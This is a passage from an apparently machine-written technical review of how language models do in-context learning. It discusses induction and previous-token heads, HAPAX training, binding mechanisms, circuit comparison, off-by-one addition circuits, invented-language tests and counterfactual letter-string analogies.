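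A later reanalysis with Llama-3.1-8B offered a simpler explanation. The walk only moves between neighbours, so copying the word that followed "apple" earlier always gives a valid answer. Ablating the 32 strongest induction heads greatly reduced accuracy but left the grid visible in the activations. Ablating previous-token heads, which copy information about each token into the next position, destroyed the grid and also stopped accuracy from improving as the text got longer.

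Previous-token heads can produce the grid because they mix each word with its neighbours. Suppose apple, bird, milk and sand form a ring in that order, and their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. Adding to each word's vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors raises the similarity to 2/3 for neighbours and 1/3 for words on opposite sides. The ring is now visible in the vectors, although nothing has represented it as a ring. In the reanalysis, one such step recovered the grid from 16 random vectors.

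The dispute isn't fully settled. The simple model does not explain why the grid appears only after a lot of text, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. The ablations show that the grid is not enough for accurate prediction, but they don't rule out that it contributes, because ablating previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the predictions. Still, similar activations for related items are weak evidence by themselves. The role codes that Yang and colleagues found have better support, because a probe could read them from prompts with entirely different tokens, where mixing neighbouring tokens would not help the probe.

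### Training a model with less copying

If in-context learning in general grew out of copying, a model that was bad at copying should also be bad at learning tasks from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a training method called HAPAX, which ignores the model's errors on tokens that an induction head could predict. It leaves position j out of the training loss if the pair of tokens at j−1 and j has already occurred in the same context window. The loss is then

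L = −(1/|U|) Σ log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1)), summed over the positions t in U,

where U is the set of positions that remain. The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of them from the loss.

After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, for which the researchers excluded the same number of positions at random, reached 93.5%, so less training signal alone does not explain the loss of copying. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads developed a strong induction pattern, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

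Şahin and colleagues then tested the fully trained models on 34 tasks whose answers must come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming capitals. Each prompt contained five examples. In the comparison below, none of them had the same answer as the question, so copying an earlier answer could not help.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11 | 12.4% | 21.4% |
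| Algorithmic | 8 | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic | 4 | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation | 8 | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level | 3 | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All | 34 | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the examples could include the right answer, the two models were about equal overall, at 20.6% and 19.5%. Part of the ordinary model's score must therefore have come from copying answers. Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model, and its performance still depended on them. Both models scored low. The main comparison used one run of each, but further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

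The HAPAX results are good evidence that learning familiar tasks from examples doesn't require strong copying. They don't show that the surviving ability is abstract, because the model could have stored routines for capitals and translation. They are also little evidence about the ABA task, whose answer is in the prompt, and the HAPAX model generally did worse on tasks of that kind. Şahin and colleagues give the example "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the model only has to copy the first word of the list, "pen".

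Testing the HAPAX model on ABA prompts would be informative, but a wrong answer could mean either that the model failed to work out the rule or that it worked out the rule and then failed to copy "ks". Patching or a probe could distinguish these by checking whether the third item of each example carries a role code. HAPAX does not remove the incentive to learn such a code, because it excludes only repeated pairs. In "iac ilege iac", the second "iac" repeats an earlier token, but the pair "ilege iac" is new, so the model still learns from it.

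### Copying by column

Copying the first word of a list is also a shortcut on the ABA task. A model could treat the lines as rows of a table and copy from the first column for ABA and the second for ABB, whatever the items are.

The mechanism would still have to choose the column, and it could not do so reliably from the layout alone (the number of lines, the items per line and the carets between them). ABA and ABB prompts have the same layout, so it would choose the first column with the same probability for both. If that probability is q, it is right with probability q on ABA prompts and at most 1 − q on ABB prompts, which averages to 50% at best. Llama-3.1 70B did far better, so it must have compared tokens within the examples, because the rules differ only in which items match.

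The model might derive a code for role A from the comparison, or just an instruction to copy from the first column. Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads locate items in earlier lines mainly by their position in the line, which fits the second possibility. The ABA and ABB rules can't distinguish the two possibilities because role A is always in the first column.

A better test would use a relation whose roles move between columns. For example, the fourth item could repeat whichever of the first three items occurs twice:

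- The first line is "iac iac ilege iac".
- The second line is "yi ptest ptest ptest".
- The last line is "ks ixe ks", followed by a gap.

The fourth item matches the second in both examples, so a model could answer "ixe" by copying the second column instead of answering "ks" by applying the relation. This prompt shows only which rule the model uses when both fit the examples. Adding the line "dal prin dal dal" rules out column copying, since no column matches the fourth item in all three examples.

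A model might also be more likely to predict any token that has just been repeated. Researchers can control for this by pairing the relation with its opposite, in which the fourth item repeats the item that occurs once.

| Example lines | Fourth item | Answer after "ks ixe ixe" |
|---|---|---|
| "iac iac ilege iac", "yi ptest ptest ptest", "dal prin dal dal" | The item that occurs twice | "ixe" |
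| "iac iac ilege ilege", "yi ptest ptest yi", "dal prin dal prin" | The item that occurs once | "ks" |

The last line is the same in both prompts, so any fixed preference for a column or for repeated tokens gives the wrong answer to one of them. The model could still answer both correctly by finding the example whose items match in the same places as the last line, here "yi ptest ptest", and copying from the column that held the right answer in that example. With longer lines, the experimenter can end with an arrangement that none of the examples had. After "iac iac ilege yi iac" and "dal prin ptest ptest ptest", the line "ks ixe ks mor" should continue with "ks" if the rule is to repeat the item that occurs twice. No single column fits both examples, and neither example has its matching items in the first and third places.

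Patching could then show what the code contains. The researcher would take an activation from a prompt with the "occurs once" rule that ends in "mor mor tul", where the answer is "tul" in column three, and copy it into a prompt with the "occurs twice" rule that ends in "ks ixe ixe", where the answer is "ixe". The answer should change to "ks" if the activation carries the relation and stay "ixe" if it carries only the column.

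### Binding by position or by name

Position may also play a part in how a model binds items. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that models give matching codes, called binding identifiers, to items that belong together. If a prompt states that the capital of Mor is Tul and the capital of Ven is Osk, then "Mor" and "Tul" have one code and "Ven" and "Osk" have another. The codes do not depend on the names, so this form of binding is content-independent.

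Such a code could be little more than a number for each statement. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes retrieval by position as the prevailing view. On that view, the model works out that Ven is in the second statement and then fetches the capital from that statement. The paper proposes two other mechanisms that models may also use. In the lexical mechanism, the model finds the statement that contains "Ven" and outputs the item bound to it. In the reflexive mechanism, an earlier step has already identified the answer, and the model uses a pointer to that token, which works only if the token is in the prompt.

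Patching can separate these mechanisms if each predicts a different answer. Here is an invented example with two prompts that list the same names in different combinations:

- The source prompt pairs Ven with Prin, Mor with Osk, Yi with Tul and Dal with Kes, in that order, and asks for the capital of Ven.
- The target prompt pairs Mor with Tul, Ven with Osk, Yi with Prin and Dal with Kes, and asks for the capital of Dal.

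| What the activation from the source prompt carries | Answer to the target prompt after patching |
|---|---|
| The position of the statement (first) | "Tul" |
| The name in the question ("Ven") | "Osk" |
| A pointer to the answer ("Prin") | "Prin" |
| Nothing relevant | "Kes" |

All three mechanisms give the right answer in an unpatched prompt whatever the names are. Reordering the statements doesn't expose the positional mechanism either, because the model recomputes the position each time. But when the names change, only the positional code stays the same. Requiring content independence of whichever activation leads to the answer would therefore favour a code that records only order over one that identifies the country in question. The requirement makes sense for a code that represents a relation, such as "is the capital of", but it is a poor test of binding, where the model has to keep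 track of particular fillers.

### Arbitrary and novel tokens

The fragments in the ABA task are arbitrary but not novel. Yang and colleagues drew them from the model's vocabulary, so most of them probably appeared many times in its pretraining data. Even if "iac" and "ilege" have no learned association with each other, each has an embedding that training has adjusted to work with the rest of the model.

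This could be important because the circuit has to detect that two tokens are the same. In simplified form, an attention head scores a match between tokens with embeddings x and y as

s(x, y) = xᵀMy,

where M is a matrix learned in training. Suppose embeddings have three dimensions but all trained tokens differ only in the first two, and M has learned to keep those two and discard the third. A trained token at (1, 0, 0) scores 1 with itself and 0 with another at (0, 1, 0), so the head detects repetition correctly. But a novel token at (0, 0, 1) scores 0 even with itself. A head like this would pass every test with random vocabulary items and still lack a general notion of sameness. Its failure resembles that of the network Marcus described, which copied the binary digits that had varied in training but not the one that hadn't.

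Familiarity affects copying in small models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on a task with random words. The model sees five words, followed by a target word and ten distractors. It then sees the first five words again and has to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into bands by how often they occur in the models' public training text. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, was right 30% of the time in the lowest-frequency of the four main bands and 67% in the highest. The other four models scored at least 92.9% in every band.

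Even in those models, the correct answer emerged later for rarer words, at 78 to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72% for common ones. The four frequency bands span roughly a 150-fold range, but they include only lowercase whole words with trained embeddings. The results suggest that larger models need little exposure to a word to copy it, but do not show whether they could copy a word they had never encountered.

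Under-trained tokens, which hardly ever occur in the model's training text, come closer to that case. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find them automatically. An experimenter can go further and replace a token's embedding with a random vector, which training has not adjusted.

| Fillers | What success would show | What failure could mean instead of a missing relation |
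|---|---|---|
| Random vocabulary items | The model does not need stored links between these items | The items' own associations interfered |
| Under-trained tokens | The model hardly needs a trained embedding | The model cannot tell such tokens apart, or cannot output them |
| Random embeddings | The model does not need a trained embedding at all | The vector is unlike anything the later layers can process |

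Failure with novel tokens is hard to interpret. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters during training, affects rare tokens disproportionately. Under-trained tokens may therefore have embeddings too weak for the model to tell apart. To produce a token, the model also needs a suitable vector for it at the output, and a random input vector has no corresponding output token unless the experimenter adds one.

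Using novel tokens only in the examples would avoid the output problem. The last line would still be "ks ixe", so the model could answer with an ordinary token, but it would have to infer the rule from repetitions of unfamiliar tokens. The experimenter should also check, for instance with a probe, that the model can distinguish the novel tokens. If their embeddings are random, matching the length and spread of real embeddings makes it less likely that the model fails only because the input is strange. If the model still solved the problem, its ability to detect sameness would not depend on having learned each token separately.

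### When two circuits are the same mechanism

A model might solve the ABA problem with one circuit for fragments that usually end words and another for fragments that usually begin them. Each circuit would work for many fillers, and averaging results over random prompts could combine the two. Finding a circuit for each kind of filler and measuring their overlap may not reliably detect this, because recent work shows that overlap can overstate or understate how similarly two circuits work.

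Circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues used an automated method that removes connections between components as long as the output hardly changes. They ran it three times on each frequency band and on a mixture of bands, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. They measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, but repeated runs on the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the difference came from the search method.

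A better test is whether the parts found on one band also help on the others. For each band, Makou and colleagues took the connections found only there, added them to those found in every condition, and calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other bands / gain in accuracy on the same band.

This measure is built like Wessel's matched-against-shuffled ratio, and a value near 1 again means that content makes little difference. It ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. Activations were also interchangeable in the four larger models, where copying the last-position activation from one prompt to another changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time. Whether the prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

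To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two mechanisms had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one mechanism. Transfer efficiency between the two mechanisms was about zero (−0.06).

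This control shows that the method can distinguish using the prompt from recalling a stored pair when the two mechanisms are cleanly separated, though they may not be in a large pretrained model. The frequency results are also limited to copying and, with fewer tests, subject-verb agreement, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

The opposite error is to treat shared components as evidence of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. Their circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped heavily. Under one of their two methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B,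 all six circuits included the same 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and the other three were attention heads that seemed to have general-purpose functions.

The pattern reversed when the units were individual neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 89% when the units were whole components. The same model can therefore appear to reuse one circuit for every task or to use a different one for every prompt, depending on the size of the units.

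Whether two models appear to share a circuit can also depend on how they are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied transformers trained to predict steps in formal proofs, comparing a normal model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models seemed to share most of their top ten attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

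Two circuits therefore reasonably count as the same mechanism when each works about as well on the other's content as on its own, and when patching shows that their internal codes are interchangeable. The tests should also detect a difference between mechanisms that are known to differ. By this standard, the weak correlations between head scores for antonyms and for the ABA task do not prove that the mechanisms differ.

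A researcher could test whether the same circuit handles different kinds of filler in the ABA task by sorting fragments into groups, finding a circuit for each group and testing it on the others. Wessel's patches between prompts with no tokens in common do not answer this question, because ten lines of random fragments would probably include every common kind and could activate several circuits at once. A stricter patching test would use only word endings in the donor prompt and only word beginnings in the target.

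## Tests with relations absent from pretraining

A model tested with new fillers can still use a routine it learned in pretraining, such as repeating the first item of a line. If the relation itself is new, the model has no stored pairs or routine to draw on and must work out the relation from the prompt.

### An invented relation

Suppose an experimenter invents a relation called "vorn". The vorn of a country is the last letter of its capital followed by the first letter of the country's name. The prompt does not state this rule. It gives the cases "France: sf", "Italy: ei" and "Egypt: oe", and then asks for Peru. The capital of Peru is Lima, so the answer is "ap". Other methods give different answers:

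| What the model does | Answer for Peru |
|---|---|
| Recalls the word most closely linked to Peru | "Lima" |
| Runs a stored task that also gives two letters, such as naming country codes | "pe" |
| Copies an answer from the examples | "sf", "ei" or "oe" |
| Applies the new relation | "ap" |

Guessing would rarely work, because there are 676 two-letter combinations. The experimenter would test many other held-out countries and check separately that the model can name their capitals and spell them, since its input is tokens, not letters. Patching could then show whether the model has an internal representation of the relation. If it does, copying that representation into a run on a prompt whose examples are country codes should change the answer for Kenya from "ke" to "ik", which takes its letters from Nairobi and Kenya.

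A random list of pairs would be just as unfamiliar, but it would be useless as a test. If the experimenter gave France the code "tul", Italy "ks" and Egypt "mor" at random, nothing in the prompt would determine the code for Peru. Even if the model knew that the list matched N countries with N known codes, one each, and had seen k of the pairs, its best possible accuracy on the others would be

1 / (N − k).

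A relation absent from pretraining must also be regular enough for the examples to determine the held-out answers. Suppose a new relation arbitrarily pairs ten countries with ten different answers, and the prompt shows three of the pairs. The model can only guess the answer for any other country, with a one in seven chance of being right, however good it is at abstraction. Asking about a country from the examples would only test copying.

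### Recognising a task and learning one

An early attempt to separate stored tasks from new ones came from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They distinguished task recognition, in which the examples identify a task that the model already knows, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. In pure recognition, the model's prediction depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the prompt, but not on how the prompt pairs them. The researchers used 16 classification datasets, on problems such as whether a review is positive, and varied the labels in the examples:

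| Setting | Labels in the examples | Ability it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Both |
| Random | Drawn at random from the usual labels | Recognition |
| Abstract | Symbols such as 0 and 1, matched to the classes anew for each prompt | Learning |

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with correct labels after only 16 examples.

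The abstract setting avoids the problem with random lists because all positive reviews share a symbol, so the examples determine how to label new reviews. But the distinction between positive and negative reviews is already familiar. A model could recognise the sentiment task and learn only that 1 now stands for "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might map the examples back to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. Their results therefore show that large models can attach new labels to a known relation, but not that they can learn a new one.

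Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tended to be worse when the competition was stronger. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) examined recognition more directly by checking whether an example such as Germany and Berlin triggers the word "capital" inside the model. It reported that models recognised the task in some datasets but not in others.

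Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, assigned task recognition and task learning to different attention heads. They scored each head for recognition by how much of its output lies in the directions for the possible labels, and for learning by how far its output favours the correct label over the others. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning.

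Yang, Cho and Inoue define task recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do. For Pan and colleagues, a model that uses its existing knowledge to call a glowing review "positive" is recognising the task. Yang, Cho and Inoue limit recognition to knowing that the answer is "positive" or "negative", and they count a head that favours the right one towards task learning, even if it uses knowledge from pretraining. Finding task-learning heads in this sense is therefore not evidence that a model can form a new relation.

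### Off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, looked for the circuit that models use to apply a rule they are unlikely to have been trained on. Given "1+1=3", "2+2=5" and "3+3=", a model that follows the examples answers 7, because each result is one more than the true sum. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on numbers up to 999. The correct answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not copy it. Every model improved with more examples, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight.

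Most of the circuit analysis used Gemma-2 9B and single-digit numbers. The method was path patching, a form of activation patching that follows a component's effect along a chosen route to another component. The researchers copied activations from ordinary sums into off-by-one sums and measured how far the answer moved from 7 back towards 6:

r = [F(patched) − F(off-by-one)] / [F(off-by-one) − F(ordinary)],

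where F is the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores ordinary addition scores −100%. In one experiment, F averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. A patch that raised the second figure to 1.00 would score 2.26 / −8.43, or about −27%. One head in layer 39 had a score of that size.

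The circuit they found contains 18 of the model's 672 attention heads:

- Eight previous-token heads work at the answers in the examples. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model has already drafted the answer 2. When the next token turns out to be 3, these heads look back at the equals sign and, in the researchers' account, register the difference.
- Six function induction heads work at the last equals sign. They attend to the answers in the examples and add the "+1" to the residual stream.
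- Four consolidation heads, in the last two layers, seem to weigh 6 against 7. Their exact role is unclear.

The first two groups are arranged like the two heads of the ordinary induction mechanism, but they carry forward an operation instead of a token.

With 16 examples, Gemma-2 answered 86% of the off-by-one problems correctly. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

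A further experiment tested whether the heads carry "+1" separately from any particular sum. In the prompt "2=2", "3=", the model should repeat the 3. The researchers added the heads' outputs from off-by-one prompts and repeated this for every digit. Each head contributed a different part of the operation. One promoted the next number up, another promoted all larger digits, and another suppressed the original digit. Together, nine heads (the original six and three weaker ones) made the next number up more likely. This comes close to meeting the causal condition for content independence, since the same operation worked on different fillers and in a prompt with no addition, but the test covered only ten digits.

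The circuit is also incomplete. With the rest of the model's heads knocked out, F on off-by-one prompts was 0.56, which recovers 78.4% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. But F was still positive, meaning the circuit alone slightly favoured 6 over 7 on average. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, enough for the circuit to favour 7.

Ye and colleagues found the same groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, although Mistral's consolidation heads gave weak signals. In Llama-2, the function induction heads were all in the last few layers, and none were among the top ten heads that Todd and colleagues identified for function vectors.

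They then reused the six Gemma-2 heads in four other tasks:

| Task | Ordinary answer | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | 4+3=7 | 4+3=9 |
| Multiple-choice questions, with the answer moved on by one letter | B | C |
| Caesar cipher, which moves each letter along the alphabet | c | e |
| Addition in base 8 | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 |

Ablating the heads greatly reduced accuracy on all four tasks, and the model went back to giving ordinary answers. Some accuracy remained on the quiz questions and the cipher, so other heads must contribute to those two tasks.

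Base-8 addition shows why reuse of a mechanism doesn't prove that a model has learned the relation. In base 8, a column carries at 8 instead of 10, so the last digit of 25+16 goes up by 2 (from 41 to 43), both digits of 13+35 change (from 48 to 50), and 60+16 is still 76. Gemma-2 had learned to add 2 occasionally, but not when to do so. It correctly left the sum alone in 93% of cases that needed no correction, but made the right correction in only 14% of cases where just the last digit had to change and 16% of cases where both did.

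### Rules made of familiar parts

Addition and counting on by one are both extremely common in pretraining text. Only their combination is unusual, so off-by-one addition may not count as a new relation.

*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) sets out three hypotheses about in-context learning. Under task selection, examples can identify only tasks that occurred in pretraining. Under meta-learning, a model can also learn some tasks absent from pretraining. Under structured task selection, a compromise between the two, a model can identify a new task if it is a composition of simpler tasks from pretraining. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) similarly attributes in-context learning to recombining operations found in natural language. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2026), experiments by Li and colleagues in 2024 provide evidence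 that models can carry out new tasks by composing learned components.

If off-by-one addition was absent from pretraining, success on it counts against simple task selection. Success does not distinguish composition from meta-learning, because it is expected under both. The circuit fits composition well, because the model seems to do ordinary addition in earlier layers and apply the shift later.

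However, composition is not obviously a rival to relational abstraction. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated the ability to recombine known parts as the mark of structured thought. A test in which no part of the rule is familiar may be impossible to build, because any rule that an experimenter can convey in a prompt probably breaks down into steps the model already knows. The same is true of people. Still, success on these tests shows only that a model can form a new combination, not that it can acquire a new basic operation, and the ability to combine may itself be narrow.

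Ye and colleagues varied the first step widely, from a sum to a quiz answer to a letter, but the second step was nearly always a shift along a familiar sequence. When the shift depended on a condition, as in base 8, the model mostly failed. The circuit is therefore fairly independent of what it shifts, but there is no evidence that it could apply a different operation, such as doubling or reversing. Ye and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism extends to every function.

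A broader test would combine many first steps with many second steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) has suitable tasks, including 53 simple ones and 38 composites that chain simple operations. In one composite, the model translates a Spanish word into English and reverses it, so "hola" becomes "olleh". The steps are known, so a researcher can check whether a model fails the composite because it can't do one of them. Patching could then test whether a code for "reverse" taken from this task also works after a different first step.

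### Invented languages

A prompt can also define a new relation in words. The preprint *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) reports initial results from a test of the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. The researchers described the rules of made-up languages to five models without sample output in those languages. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model without instruction training, and Qwen3 both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Each model answered 50 times per rule.

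One group of prompts tested whether models merely repeat unusual material from the prompt. A control prompt asked for an ordinary English story. A second prompt listed rare letter pairs but still asked for ordinary English, and a third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a language and asked for a story in it. The table shows the median share of the output's letter pairs that came from the list.

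| Model | No list | List, ordinary English | List, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Copying from the prompt can't explain this difference, because the last two prompts contain the same list. Llama used the pairs barely more often when told to write in the new language than when it only saw them listed.

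Under another pair of rules, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every clause and mark it with "-qw". When the prompt also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs but marked fewer of them correctly.

The translation tasks are closer to relational abstraction. The hardest has about 17 rules and writes sentences in digits and punctuation. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes a string that begins 354075608095!, which breaks down as follows:

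| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 354 | Pronoun, female, possession: "her" |
| 756 | Parent, female, possession: "mother's" |
| 8 | "cat" |
| 95! | "to be", past tense, positive feeling: "was happy" |

The zeros are spaces. The digit 5 means "female" after 3 or 7 but "past tense" after 9, so the model must track the role as well as the symbol. With reasoning, Qwen3's answers had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match, and were occasionally exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. On an easier translation task written in letters, all the models did better than random strings.

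These results are good evidence against the claim that models only reproduce surface patterns, but a stored task for following written instructions could also produce them. The prompts include the rules, so the tests measure whether a model can apply a relation, not whether it can infer one from examples. The rules also combine familiar operations, such as replacing a word or marking a tense, and the most successful model could apply them one at a time in its written reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues say that success does not identify how the model implements the rules, and that a model that fails may represent the rule but have trouble producing the output. Patching or a probe on the digit 5 could test whether the model encodes its two meanings separately, and whether those codes stay the same with other words.

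### Showing that a relation is absent

Any claim that a relation is absent from pretraining needs evidence about the training text. Several pretraining corpora are public, and a tool called infini-gram can search trillions of tokens for a phrase. It can also find the longest stretch at the end of a prompt that occurs in the corpus and list the tokens that followed it there. If none of these continuations gives the correct answer, a model could not have produced that answer simply by continuing a matching passage.

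Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight corpora, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for 19 strings related to their prompts and answers. Apart from two general phrases, the only string they found was a paraphrase of the rule that zero is the space symbol, and the examples they retrieved came from an embroidery manual and a forum question about email links. They also tried 12 versions of the translation prompts, some with the start of the answer filled in. The most common continuation was part of the correct answer in only one case, and there it was not the part that should have come next.

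A search of this kind can rule out exact copies, but not the same rule in other words or another notation. For off-by-one addition, finding "2+2=5" would not show that the corpus contains the rule, because it is a famous line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A better search would look for several consecutive sums that are all one too high. Even if it found none, the corpus might contain a program that adds two numbers and then adds one, and the researcher would have to decide whether that counts as the same relation. In the invented-language study, "conlang" or "constructed language" occurred more than 400,000 times in the largest corpus, so the models had probably read a great deal about invented languages, though perhaps not about the ones in the study.

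The search also has to cover the training data of the model being tested. OLMo is the only one of the five models with public training text, and it showed no detectable success on the digit task. The models that did succeed may have learned from text that nobody outside the companies that trained them can search.

Ye and colleagues describe off-by-one addition as "likely unseen or highly underrepresented" in pretraining, but do not cite a corpus search to support this. The frequency studies by Merullo, Smith and colleagues and by Makou and colleagues used public corpora, but they compared more and less familiar material and did not try to show that a relation was absent. Repeating the off-by-one experiments on an OLMo model would let a researcher find the circuit and search the model's pretraining text.

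An experimenter can also make it likely that a rule was absent from pretraining by choosing it at random from a very large set. If each step in a five-step chain can be any of 1,000 familiar operations, there are 10¹⁵ possible rules. Even if every token in a corpus of 4.6 trillion began the description of a different rule, the corpus would cover less than 0.5% of them. This argument requires no search of the corpus, so it also works for models whose training data is private. But the rules are rare combinations of common parts, so the argument cannot answer the objection about composition.

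## Tests in which the rule contradicts what the model knows

A model has no stored answer for a relation that was absent from pretraining. Researchers can also use counterfactual content, where the model has a strong stored answer but the rule in the prompt requires a different one. The output then shows whether the model followed the rule or its stored knowledge. In off-by-one addition, for example, the model would normally complete "3+3=" with 6, but the rule requires 7.

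Letter strings allow more than two answers. Suppose a prompt lists an alphabet with e and m swapped, so it begins "a b c d m f g h i j k l e n" and then continues as usual. The prompt shows [f g h i] changing to [f g h j] and asks what [i j k l] changes to.

| Last letter of the answer | What the model did |
|---|---|
| "e" | Replaced l with the next letter in the listed alphabet |
| "m" | Replaced l with the next letter in the ordinary alphabet |
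| "j" | Replaced l with j, because the example ended in j |

The answer "e" shows that the model followed the prompt over what it had learned, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents "next letter". The list contains l followed by e, so an induction head that finds l can copy e. A rule that uses the previous letter is a better test. If the first letter of [n o p q] has to move back one place, the answer is [e o p q]. An induction head cannot supply that e because it copies what comes after a token.

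Patching can show where the two answers compete. The researcher runs the same problem with the ordinary alphabet in the prompt, so that the answer is "m", and copies activations from that run into the run with the swapped alphabet. The measure is

D = logit("e") − logit("m").

Patching a component that carries the order listed in the prompt lowers D. Patching doesn't identify the components that carry the model's knowledge of the ordinary alphabet, because that knowledge favours "m" in both runs. To find them, the researcher has to ablate components and see whether D rises, or measure how much each one adds to the two logits.

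### Letter strings in permuted alphabets

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues introduced the term "counterfactual task" in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of their tasks was addition in base 9, where 25+16 is 42 instead of 41. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most counterfactual tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions. The researchers concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

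Letter strings are the best-known case because of a dispute about analogy. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved letter-string analogies at least as well as college students. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3's training data might have included similar problems. They also found that GPT-3 did poorly on problems with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters.

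Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets of each kind, and wrote 420 problems for each degree of reordering. The problems used six kinds of change to a string, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter, or sorting the string. They also made two alphabets from non-letter symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, 134 people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with reordered alphabets and worse still with symbols.

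Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking for the letter just before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter at least 99% of the time for every kind of alphabet, and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell argued that a model with a general procedure for analogies would have done about as well on the new alphabets as on the ordinary one.

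Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the trouble was counting. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting items in a list. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. One problem used a shuffled alphabet that includes the stretches "k w b f z t" and "q a h v g m". In the problem, [q a h v] changes to [q a h m], and the question is what [k w b f] changes to. GPT-4 wrote code that found v at position 15 and m at position 17, counting from 0. It inferred that the last letter moves forward two places and gave the correct answer, [k w b t]. The prompt did not mention positions or tell GPT-4 to use code.

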